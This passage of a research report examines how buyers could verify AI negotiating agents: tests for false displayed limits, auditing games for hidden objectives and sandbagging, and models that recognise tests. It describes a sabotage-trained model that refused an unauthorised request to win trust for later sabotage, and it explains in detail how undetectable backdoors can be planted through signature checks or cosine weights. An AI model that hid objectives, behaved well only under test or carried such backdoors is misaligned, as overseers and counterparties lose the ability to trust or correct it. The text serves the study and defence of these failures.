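The last step checks whether the test can detect a deceptive display. The tester trains another agent of the same design and rewards it for profit against simulated buyers who base their offers on its display. This agent can earn more by displaying $1.25 while remaining willing to accept $1.00. A good result for the original agent is weak evidence unless the earlier steps expose this second agent. The training might also teach the second agent to leak information through the display's last digits, so the tester should vary those too.

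### False alarms, chance and moving limits

An honest agent can fail the test. A display far outside the range it trained on may confuse it. An agent may also notice that a display of $1.10 conflicts with the $1.00 still in its instructions, and partly correct what looks like a mistake. In that case, the tester has correctly found that something besides the display influences the decision, but the agent isn't being dishonest.

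False alarms matter more when most sellers are honest. Suppose 20 sellers in 100 have false displays, and the test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It flags 16 dishonest sellers and 8 honest ones, so a third of those it flags are honest. Four of the 76 sellers who pass are dishonest.

Many agents, including most language models, choose partly at random, so they may accept an offer once and refuse it the next time. The tester then has to estimate the price the agent accepts half the time. Suppose each extra cent near this price raises the chance of acceptance by 12 percentage points. With 100 trials, the margin of error is about 10 points, or less than a cent, which is precise enough to tell $1.04 from $1.10. With four trials, it is about 50 points, or 4 cents. An agent that chooses partly at random also has no single worst price that it will accept. If it accepts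 $0.90 one time in 50, a buyer who can keep repeating that offer will eventually get the rice for $0.90.

An agent can also have good reasons to change its limit during the talks. Suppose the tester raises the displayed limit to $1.10 in round one, and in round two the agent learns of a glut of rice and recalculates its limit as $0.95. The recalculation overwrites the edit, so by round three the display appears to have had no effect. The tester should therefore edit the display immediately before a decision. To test the recalculation separately, the tester can change the market news and check that the displayed limit moves by the right amount.

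### Searching ordinary models for a hidden objective

Without a readable design, it is hard for a tester even to begin, because nobody knows where the goal is. Researchers have measured how well people and AI systems handle this problem in auditing games, where one group gives a model a hidden objective or behaviour and another group tries to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model had been taught 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless film recommendations, and further training had taught it to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical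 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A buyer would rarely have access to a seller's training data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After they trained it not to confess, automated questioning almost never got it to mention its objective, even when the questioner already knew what it was. They found an internal feature that activated whenever the model exploited one of several flaws. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, and they were unsure whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

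Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the 2025 game with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the win rate to 42%. These figures may overstate its ability, since the researchers had also used the game to develop the investigator.

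For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many document openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

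Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than this on average, but they sometimes helped. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then explicitly penalised in training for confessing to it. A stronger investigator would probably succeed more often, although stronger models might also hide more of their behaviour.

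False alarms were the main problem in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team that built five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the investigating team had classified one model correctly, having missed a sandbagger and flagged all three decoys. The double negatives had set off its internal deception detectors. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the decoys too.

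The most successful audit involved models that weren't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher and an AI auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. The researcher correctly classified all five within two hours. The AI auditor's summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, because averaging over about 2,100 conversations obscured the evidence against the other two. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

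### Agents that recognize a test

A tester learns little from an agent that behaves differently in tests and in real deals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple detector trained on each model's activations ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model's recognition of a test can bias the results in either direction. The model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

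One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how this could defeat a test. When an employee pressed it to release an AI model without authorization, it considered whether the request was a test. It refused, reasoning that this might earn it more trust and therefore more freedom for sabotage later. The auditors could read this reasoning, but another model might not write it down.

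Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

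A dishonest seller's agent could display $1.25, obey the display whenever it suspected a test, and accept $1.00 from real buyers who held out. It would pass the first four steps. The fifth step would reveal this weakness only if the deliberately dishonest agent had also been tested during training, which would give it a reason to learn to recognize tests.

One remedy is to test the agent on copies of real negotiations rather than invented ones. The edit could still reveal the test, since a display that conflicts with the owner's instructions is a clue. Another remedy is to change the agent's internal representation of whether it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users.

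A readable design can offer stronger evidence. If the rule that accepts or refuses a final offer receives only the price and the displayed limit, the agent's suspicion that the buyer is a tester can't directly affect the decision. However, if a neural network sets the limit, it could still set a different one during tests.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In the paper's example, a company that trains a loan-approval classifier for a bank could sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

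One of their methods works on any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker.

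The other method also hides the backdoor from anyone reading the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two kinds of simple network. One has a single hidden layer, and its answer to an input x is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

Training sets the w's, while the g's and b's are random numbers drawn beforehand. A dishonest developer draws the g's so that, for some secret k, every product g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the answer. The developer does everything else honestly, and the g's look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without k.

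These results assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems. The signature method requires only that secure signatures exist. The cosine method requires that some problems about lattices are hard, where a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand quantum computers, rests on similar problems. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, so they give no direct reason to doubt the lattice assumption. If a signature scheme turned out to be weak, a developer could switch to another, because the method works with nearly any scheme.

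With the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can find k by subtraction. The signature backdoor doesn't have this flaw, because a signature for one input doesn't work for another.

Backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples are easier to uncover. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger rule. The attacker taught a model the rule by training it on such examples, so a defender can learn the rule by running the same training on similar examples.

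Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than chance. This result helps a seller if an outsider has poisoned its training data. It doesn't protect a buyer from the seller's owner, who can edit the weights directly. The buyer would also seldom have examples of the trigger.

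### Which readable designs escape

These results don't apply to a readable design when a tester can check every path from the offer to the decision. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who has the whole program and must judge whether a given input is a trigger. The attacker has to change the program's answer on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for programs in general.

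Small decision trees are an exception, at least when all inputs are equally likely. To change so few answers, the attacker has to send the trigger down a branch that few inputs reach, so the defender only has to run the tree once and see which branch the input takes. If each test splits the inputs evenly, a branch 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million, and an offer that lands there deserves suspicion.

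A rule that sees only a final price is safer still, because a buyer can try every possible price. A secure signature needs far more possibilities than anyone could try, so it doesn't fit in a price. The other designs offer less:

| Part of the agent | Can a tester rule out a backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Small decision tree, or a short rule over a few numbers | Yes, by checking every branch or every price |
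| Long or deliberately obscured program | Not in general, though a buyer can refuse code that comes without a proof |
| Formula that follows a concept bottleneck | Yes for the formula, if nothing bypasses it, but not for the network that computes the concepts |
| Neurosymbolic agent that takes final offers on a form | Yes for the rule that accepts or refuses, but not for a network that sets the limit or writes the messages |
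| Sparse or modular network | Only for parts with no connection to the decision |

If an agent still contains a neural network, a buyer might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Retraining may not work, because a developer can rebuild any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. They also analyse adding random noise to the input and averaging the network's answers, which defeats triggers much smaller than the noise. However, a developer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

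### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had one team hide a goal in an inherently interpretable agent and another team try to find it, although the relevant work is scattered across several fields. Ward and colleagues trained a modular model that learned to cheat, but they already knew about the cheating and had chosen where to put it.

The nearest case involves image classifiers with concept bottlenecks, though it concerns a hidden trigger rather than a hidden goal. *CAT* (2024) describes an attack that plants a trigger among a classifier's named concepts, such as beak length and wing colour, during training. The trigger is a particular combination of concepts that otherwise matter little. The classifier works normally until that combination appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence. A reader can see the trigger's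 concepts in the bottleneck, but would still have to work out which of the many possible combinations was dangerous.

An auditing game for readable negotiators would be simple to set up. One team would build sellers with displayed limits and give some of them a hidden record like the one in the rice example. The other team would examine the sellers and try to identify which displays were false. The game would need more than the five models used in the sandbagging and sabotage games, because an auditor who tossed a coin for each seller would sort all five correctly one time in 32, compared with about one time in a million for 20 sellers.

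## Disclosing an agent and proving it is the one that will act

Others can test an agent's displayed limit only if the owner lets them examine the agent. Even an honest owner may refuse, because an inspection can reveal more than the one fact the owner wants to prove.

### A strong country that turns inspectors away

DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries dividing a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and Country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point in Country 2's defences.

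Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 20 by going to war. A strong Country 2 has an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth 60 to it and nothing to Country 1. A weak Country 2 has a 50% chance, so war is worth 30 to each side. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong. Country 2 would accept an offer of 60 whether it is strong or weak, which would leave Country 1 with 40. Only a weak Country 2 would accept 30, but offering 30 gives Country 1 an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 = 56. Country 1 therefore offers 30, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

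If a strong Country 2 admitted inspectors, it would get an offer of just over 60. But suppose its weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. If Country 1 launches a surprise attack on the right place, it gains 10 and Country 2 loses 25. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 15. Without an inspection, Country 1 would lose 2.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would do so, leaving Country 2 with about 35. Country 2 does better by turning the inspectors away and fighting.

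In simpler cases, people who can prove a fact often end up disclosing it, a result economists call unraveling. Sellers with the highest limits prove them to rule out low offers. Buyers then infer that any silent seller has a lower limit, so the sellers with the next-highest limits prove theirs too, and this continues until buyers can infer that a silent seller has a low limit. Unraveling can fail if proof is expensive, if buyers can't tell whether a silent seller was able to prove anything, or if the proof reveals other information. For example, disclosing an agent's code to prove its limit might also reveal its owner's deadline or a bug that a buyer could exploit.

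### Disclosing only to those who disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is for each party to hand its decisions to a device with two rules. The device uses one rule to read the other parties' devices and determine whether to disclose its owner's private information to them, and the other to choose an action. In the simplest version, a device discloses this information to matching devices and cooperates with them. It punishes any other device and discloses nothing to it.

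The two countries could submit devices under which Country 2 admits inspectors, Country 1 leaves the weak point alone, and Country 2 gets 65 if it is strong and 35 if it is weak. Country 1 then averages 59, up from 56, and Country 2 gets 5 more than before in either case. If Country 2 submits a different device, Country 1's device offers Country 2 nothing and they fight. If Country 1 submits a different device, Country 2 fights without revealing its strength or its weak point.

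DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any outcome that meets two conditions:

- The parties can bring it about by acting together on everything they know.
- Each party, knowing its own private information, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it as harshly as they could while keeping their own information from it.

Outcomes that violate either condition can't be equilibria. Those that meet both include outcomes in which every worthwhile deal goes through. In the double auction, a seller with a value of 0.50 and a buyer with a value of 0.60 failed to trade, but with these devices they could trade at 0.55.

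Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem required each trader to do best by reporting honestly. The devices remove that requirement. A weak Country 2 would like the 65 meant for a strong one, and would lie to get it if it only had to report its strength. Under the devices, its share depends on what the inspectors find. It can avoid inspection only by submitting a different device, which leads to a war worth 30 to it, less than the 35 it gets by admitting the inspectors. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covered devices that could not disclose anything, so it still needed the truth-telling requirement.

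Because devices that cooperate only with exact matches are fragile, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted Oesterheld's simulating program so that it discloses to any program that discloses and cooperates in return. The program skips its simulation with a small probability ε. A dishonest program can exploit this, but it gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%. The program also withholds from each simulation its depth in the chain, because a dishonest program could otherwise cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real game.

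### What the theorem takes for granted

No current AI system or human institution meets the theorem's assumptions, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge:

- No party can fake a disclosure.
- Each party can bind itself to its device and show that the device controls what it does.
- The parties start with the same estimates of how likely each kind of opponent is.
- They share a source of random numbers.
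- Their devices aim at the same outcome. If Country 2's device demanded 75 and Country 1's offered 65, each would treat the other as a cheat.

Neural networks add a difficulty because their commitments may be implicit in millions of weights. Agents from different developers might not recognize each other's commitments unless the developers have coordinated.

A counterpart who reads an agent's device may also read its secrets at the same time. One suggested solution is a modular agent that exposes the code for its strategy and keeps its private information elsewhere. This suits a program with a named limit, because its owner could publish every line except the number. Another suggested solution is a secure box in which copies of both agents read each other in full. The copies report only the devices' decisions, and the box deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out information that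 a device withheld.

### The number, a range, or only that a deal exists

Suppose a buyer values a kilogram of rice at $2.00 and makes one final offer. The seller's limit is $1.00, but the buyer thinks it could be anything from $0.50 to $2.50, with every figure equally likely. The seller's result depends on what it proves:

| What the seller proves | Buyer's best offer | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
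| Nothing | $1.25 | 25 cents |
| Its exact limit | $1.01 | 1 cent |
| That its limit is between $0.80 and $1.20 | $1.20 | 20 cents |
| Only that a deal is possible | $1.25 | 25 cents |
| Its exact limit, in exchange for the buyer's and a price halfway between | $1.50 | 50 cents |

One-sided disclosure costs this seller 24 cents. It would help a seller with a limit of $1.60, who without it would refuse $1.25 and lose the deal.

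A range protects the seller only if someone else sets the possible ranges in advance. If sellers choose their own, a seller with a limit of $1.15 will prove a range that starts at $1.15. The buyer will then assume that anyone who proves a range of $0.80 to $1.20 has a limit close to $0.80.

Proving that a deal is possible doesn't change the buyer's best offer, but it raises the chance that an offer of $1.25 succeeds from 37.5% to 50%, which may persuade the buyer to start talking. The two agents could check whether a deal is possible by giving their limits to a program that returns only "yes" or "no". But a buyer who enters a false limit of $1.20 and gets a "yes" learns that the seller will accept $1.20. If the buyer can ask again with other figures, it can find the seller's limit in a few tries. The program would therefore have to take both limits from the agents themselves, and only once.

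The mutual exchange is the best of these options for the seller. Averaged over the seller's possible limits, it doubles the seller's gain from 14 to 28 cents per meeting, because fewer worthwhile deals fail, and leaves the buyer's gain at about 28 cents.

### Limits that leak through offers

An agent that never states its limit can still reveal it through its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an agent that buys health insurance for Alice, whose secret budget is $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017.

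Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which agents with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 raised their offers along a fixed curve. Three machine-learning programs estimated the budget to within 5% of that range in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. Rani then added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds. The programs' accuracy fell to between 32.5% and 40.2%, and an attacker that adapted to the noise reached 34.1%. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations about 1.4 times as long.

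The undefended agents were easy targets because the curve raises their last offer to the budget. The defence also has a weakness, because it caps every offer at the true budget, so about half of the noisy offers in the last round should equal it exactly. The formal privacy guarantee assumes a public cap, which the experiments didn't use. Rani also reports that the noise slightly improved the agents' results, but the measure is the agreed price divided by the private limit, so for a buyer like Alice a higher score means paying more. The attackers only watched, whereas a real counterpart could choose its offers to probe the limit and combine evidence from several negotiations.

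This is awkward for an owner who publishes an agent's strategy and hides only its limit. Suppose the published rule for a seller's asking price in round t is

ask = limit + 64 / 2^(t − 1).

An opening ask of 152 immediately reveals a limit of 88.

### Whether the inspected agent is the deployed one

Suppose the owner lets a buyer read the seller's program, and the buyer finds a limit of 88. The program that answers the final offer could still be a different one, or the same one with new instructions or a later update. The buyer can start by hashing the agent's code, weights and standing instructions together. Changing the limit from 88 to 95 would change the hash. The buyer then needs evidence that the program that answers the offer has the same hash.

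A matching fingerprint doesn't cover anything outside the agent. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before becoming readable. For example, a seller might have set up a separate program that cancels any sale below 95. Someone who inspected only the agent would not find it.

### Attestation by the chip

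With hardware attestation, the buyer relies on the chip that runs the agent:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes the matching key for checking signatures.
2. The owner loads the agent into a protected part of the chip, which the rest of the computer can't read or alter.
3. The chip computes the agent's fingerprint.
4. The buyer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.
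5. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from the inspection.

The protected agent can also create its own signing key and have the chip include it in the report. The buyer can then check that later messages, including the final acceptance, come from the same agent.

Hardware attestation adds little delay, because the chip signs a short report instead of proving each calculation. But the buyer has to trust the manufacturer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that the guarantee depends on the chip vendor's root keys, on its firmware and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels, and that it works only on certain processors. The fingerprint also covers only what the owner loaded. If the program reads its limit from a message that the owner can send at any time, the buyer can't verify the limit from the report, even when the report is valid.

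### Proving a model's output

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea, in which a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it:

1. The owner publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights and, in some systems, its hidden instructions.
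2. The model answers a message in the usual way.
3. A second program, the prover, expresses the whole calculation as equations and produces a proof that they all hold.
4. The buyer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the message and the answer.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it, because random tests catch errors. Multiplying two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check the answer, a verifier can multiply the second grid by a random list of numbers, multiply the first grid by the result, and see whether this matches the claimed answer multiplied by the original list. This check takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong answer almost never passes. Modern proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind.

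Making the proof is the expensive part. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that put the cost at 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. One is Anthropic's FlashProve, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes. The other is by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Both run on a single graphics processor:

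| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Proof size | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, 17 billion active per token) | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

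FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model. A negotiator could wait for a proof of only the final decision and release the goods when it arrives. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is negligible in a car sale but about a third of the gain from a rice deal that gains 20 cents.

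FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default its proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next word, which might be enough for a bare "accept" or "refuse". Sable covers the entire reply, including any random choices, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model entirely.

Both systems also prove a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary decimal arithmetic can vary slightly between machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. A buyer should therefore inspect and test the whole-number version, which is the one making the decision.

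Song's system works with the ordinary version and commits to the hidden instructions as well as the weights. An owner who swapped the instructions after an inspection would need a new commitment, which the buyer would notice. But the system checks only random samples of the calculation, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without being caught. That may be acceptable for a customer who wants to know which model wrote an essay, but it is more serious in a negotiation, where one altered word can turn a refusal into an acceptance.

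The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals a small part of it for checking. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. Because this method also relies on samples, it has a similar weakness.

If the owner shares the weights, the buyer can rerun the model and compare the results. *TOPLOC* does this with compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations, and in its own tests it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the buyer would also need the full prompt, which in most language-model negotiators contains the owner's negotiating limit.

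### Whether readable agents are cheaper to prove

The work needed to make a proof grows roughly in line with the amount of computation being proved, so short programs are the easiest agents to prove. A rule that compares an offer with a limit takes a few operations, while a 32-billion-parameter model performs tens of billions for every token. If the code and the limit are both public, the buyer can run the rule itself and needs no proof. If the limit is secret, the seller can commit to it before the talks and attach to each answer a short proof that the rule used the committed number. The buyer then knows that the limit didn't change during the talks, but not what it is.

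Sparse networks probably save much less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, breaks down the proving time for four models with a little over a billion parameters. The multiplications by weights, which sparsity would reduce, took only 4 to 6 seconds in total. Softmax, the step in which attention sets how much each token draws on every other, took 56–64% of the time. Sparse weights leave that step in place, and a sparse model could even take longer to prove because it needs more neurons to match a dense one. Sparsity might shorten the commitment to the weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but an owner makes that commitment only once per version.

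The results are similar for modular networks. Solberg's prover took 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 84.7 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model of nearly the same size. The second model uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, but its proof took only 30% less time.

For concept bottlenecks and neurosymbolic agents, how much the seller has to prove depends on which parts the buyer needs to check. If both sides submit final offers on a form, the seller has to prove only the rule that accepts or refuses an offer, not the network that writes its messages. If a network also sets the seller's limit, the seller has to prove that calculation too. The seller could run it once before the negotiation, prove that run and commit to the result, but the limit would then stay fixed even if the market changed.
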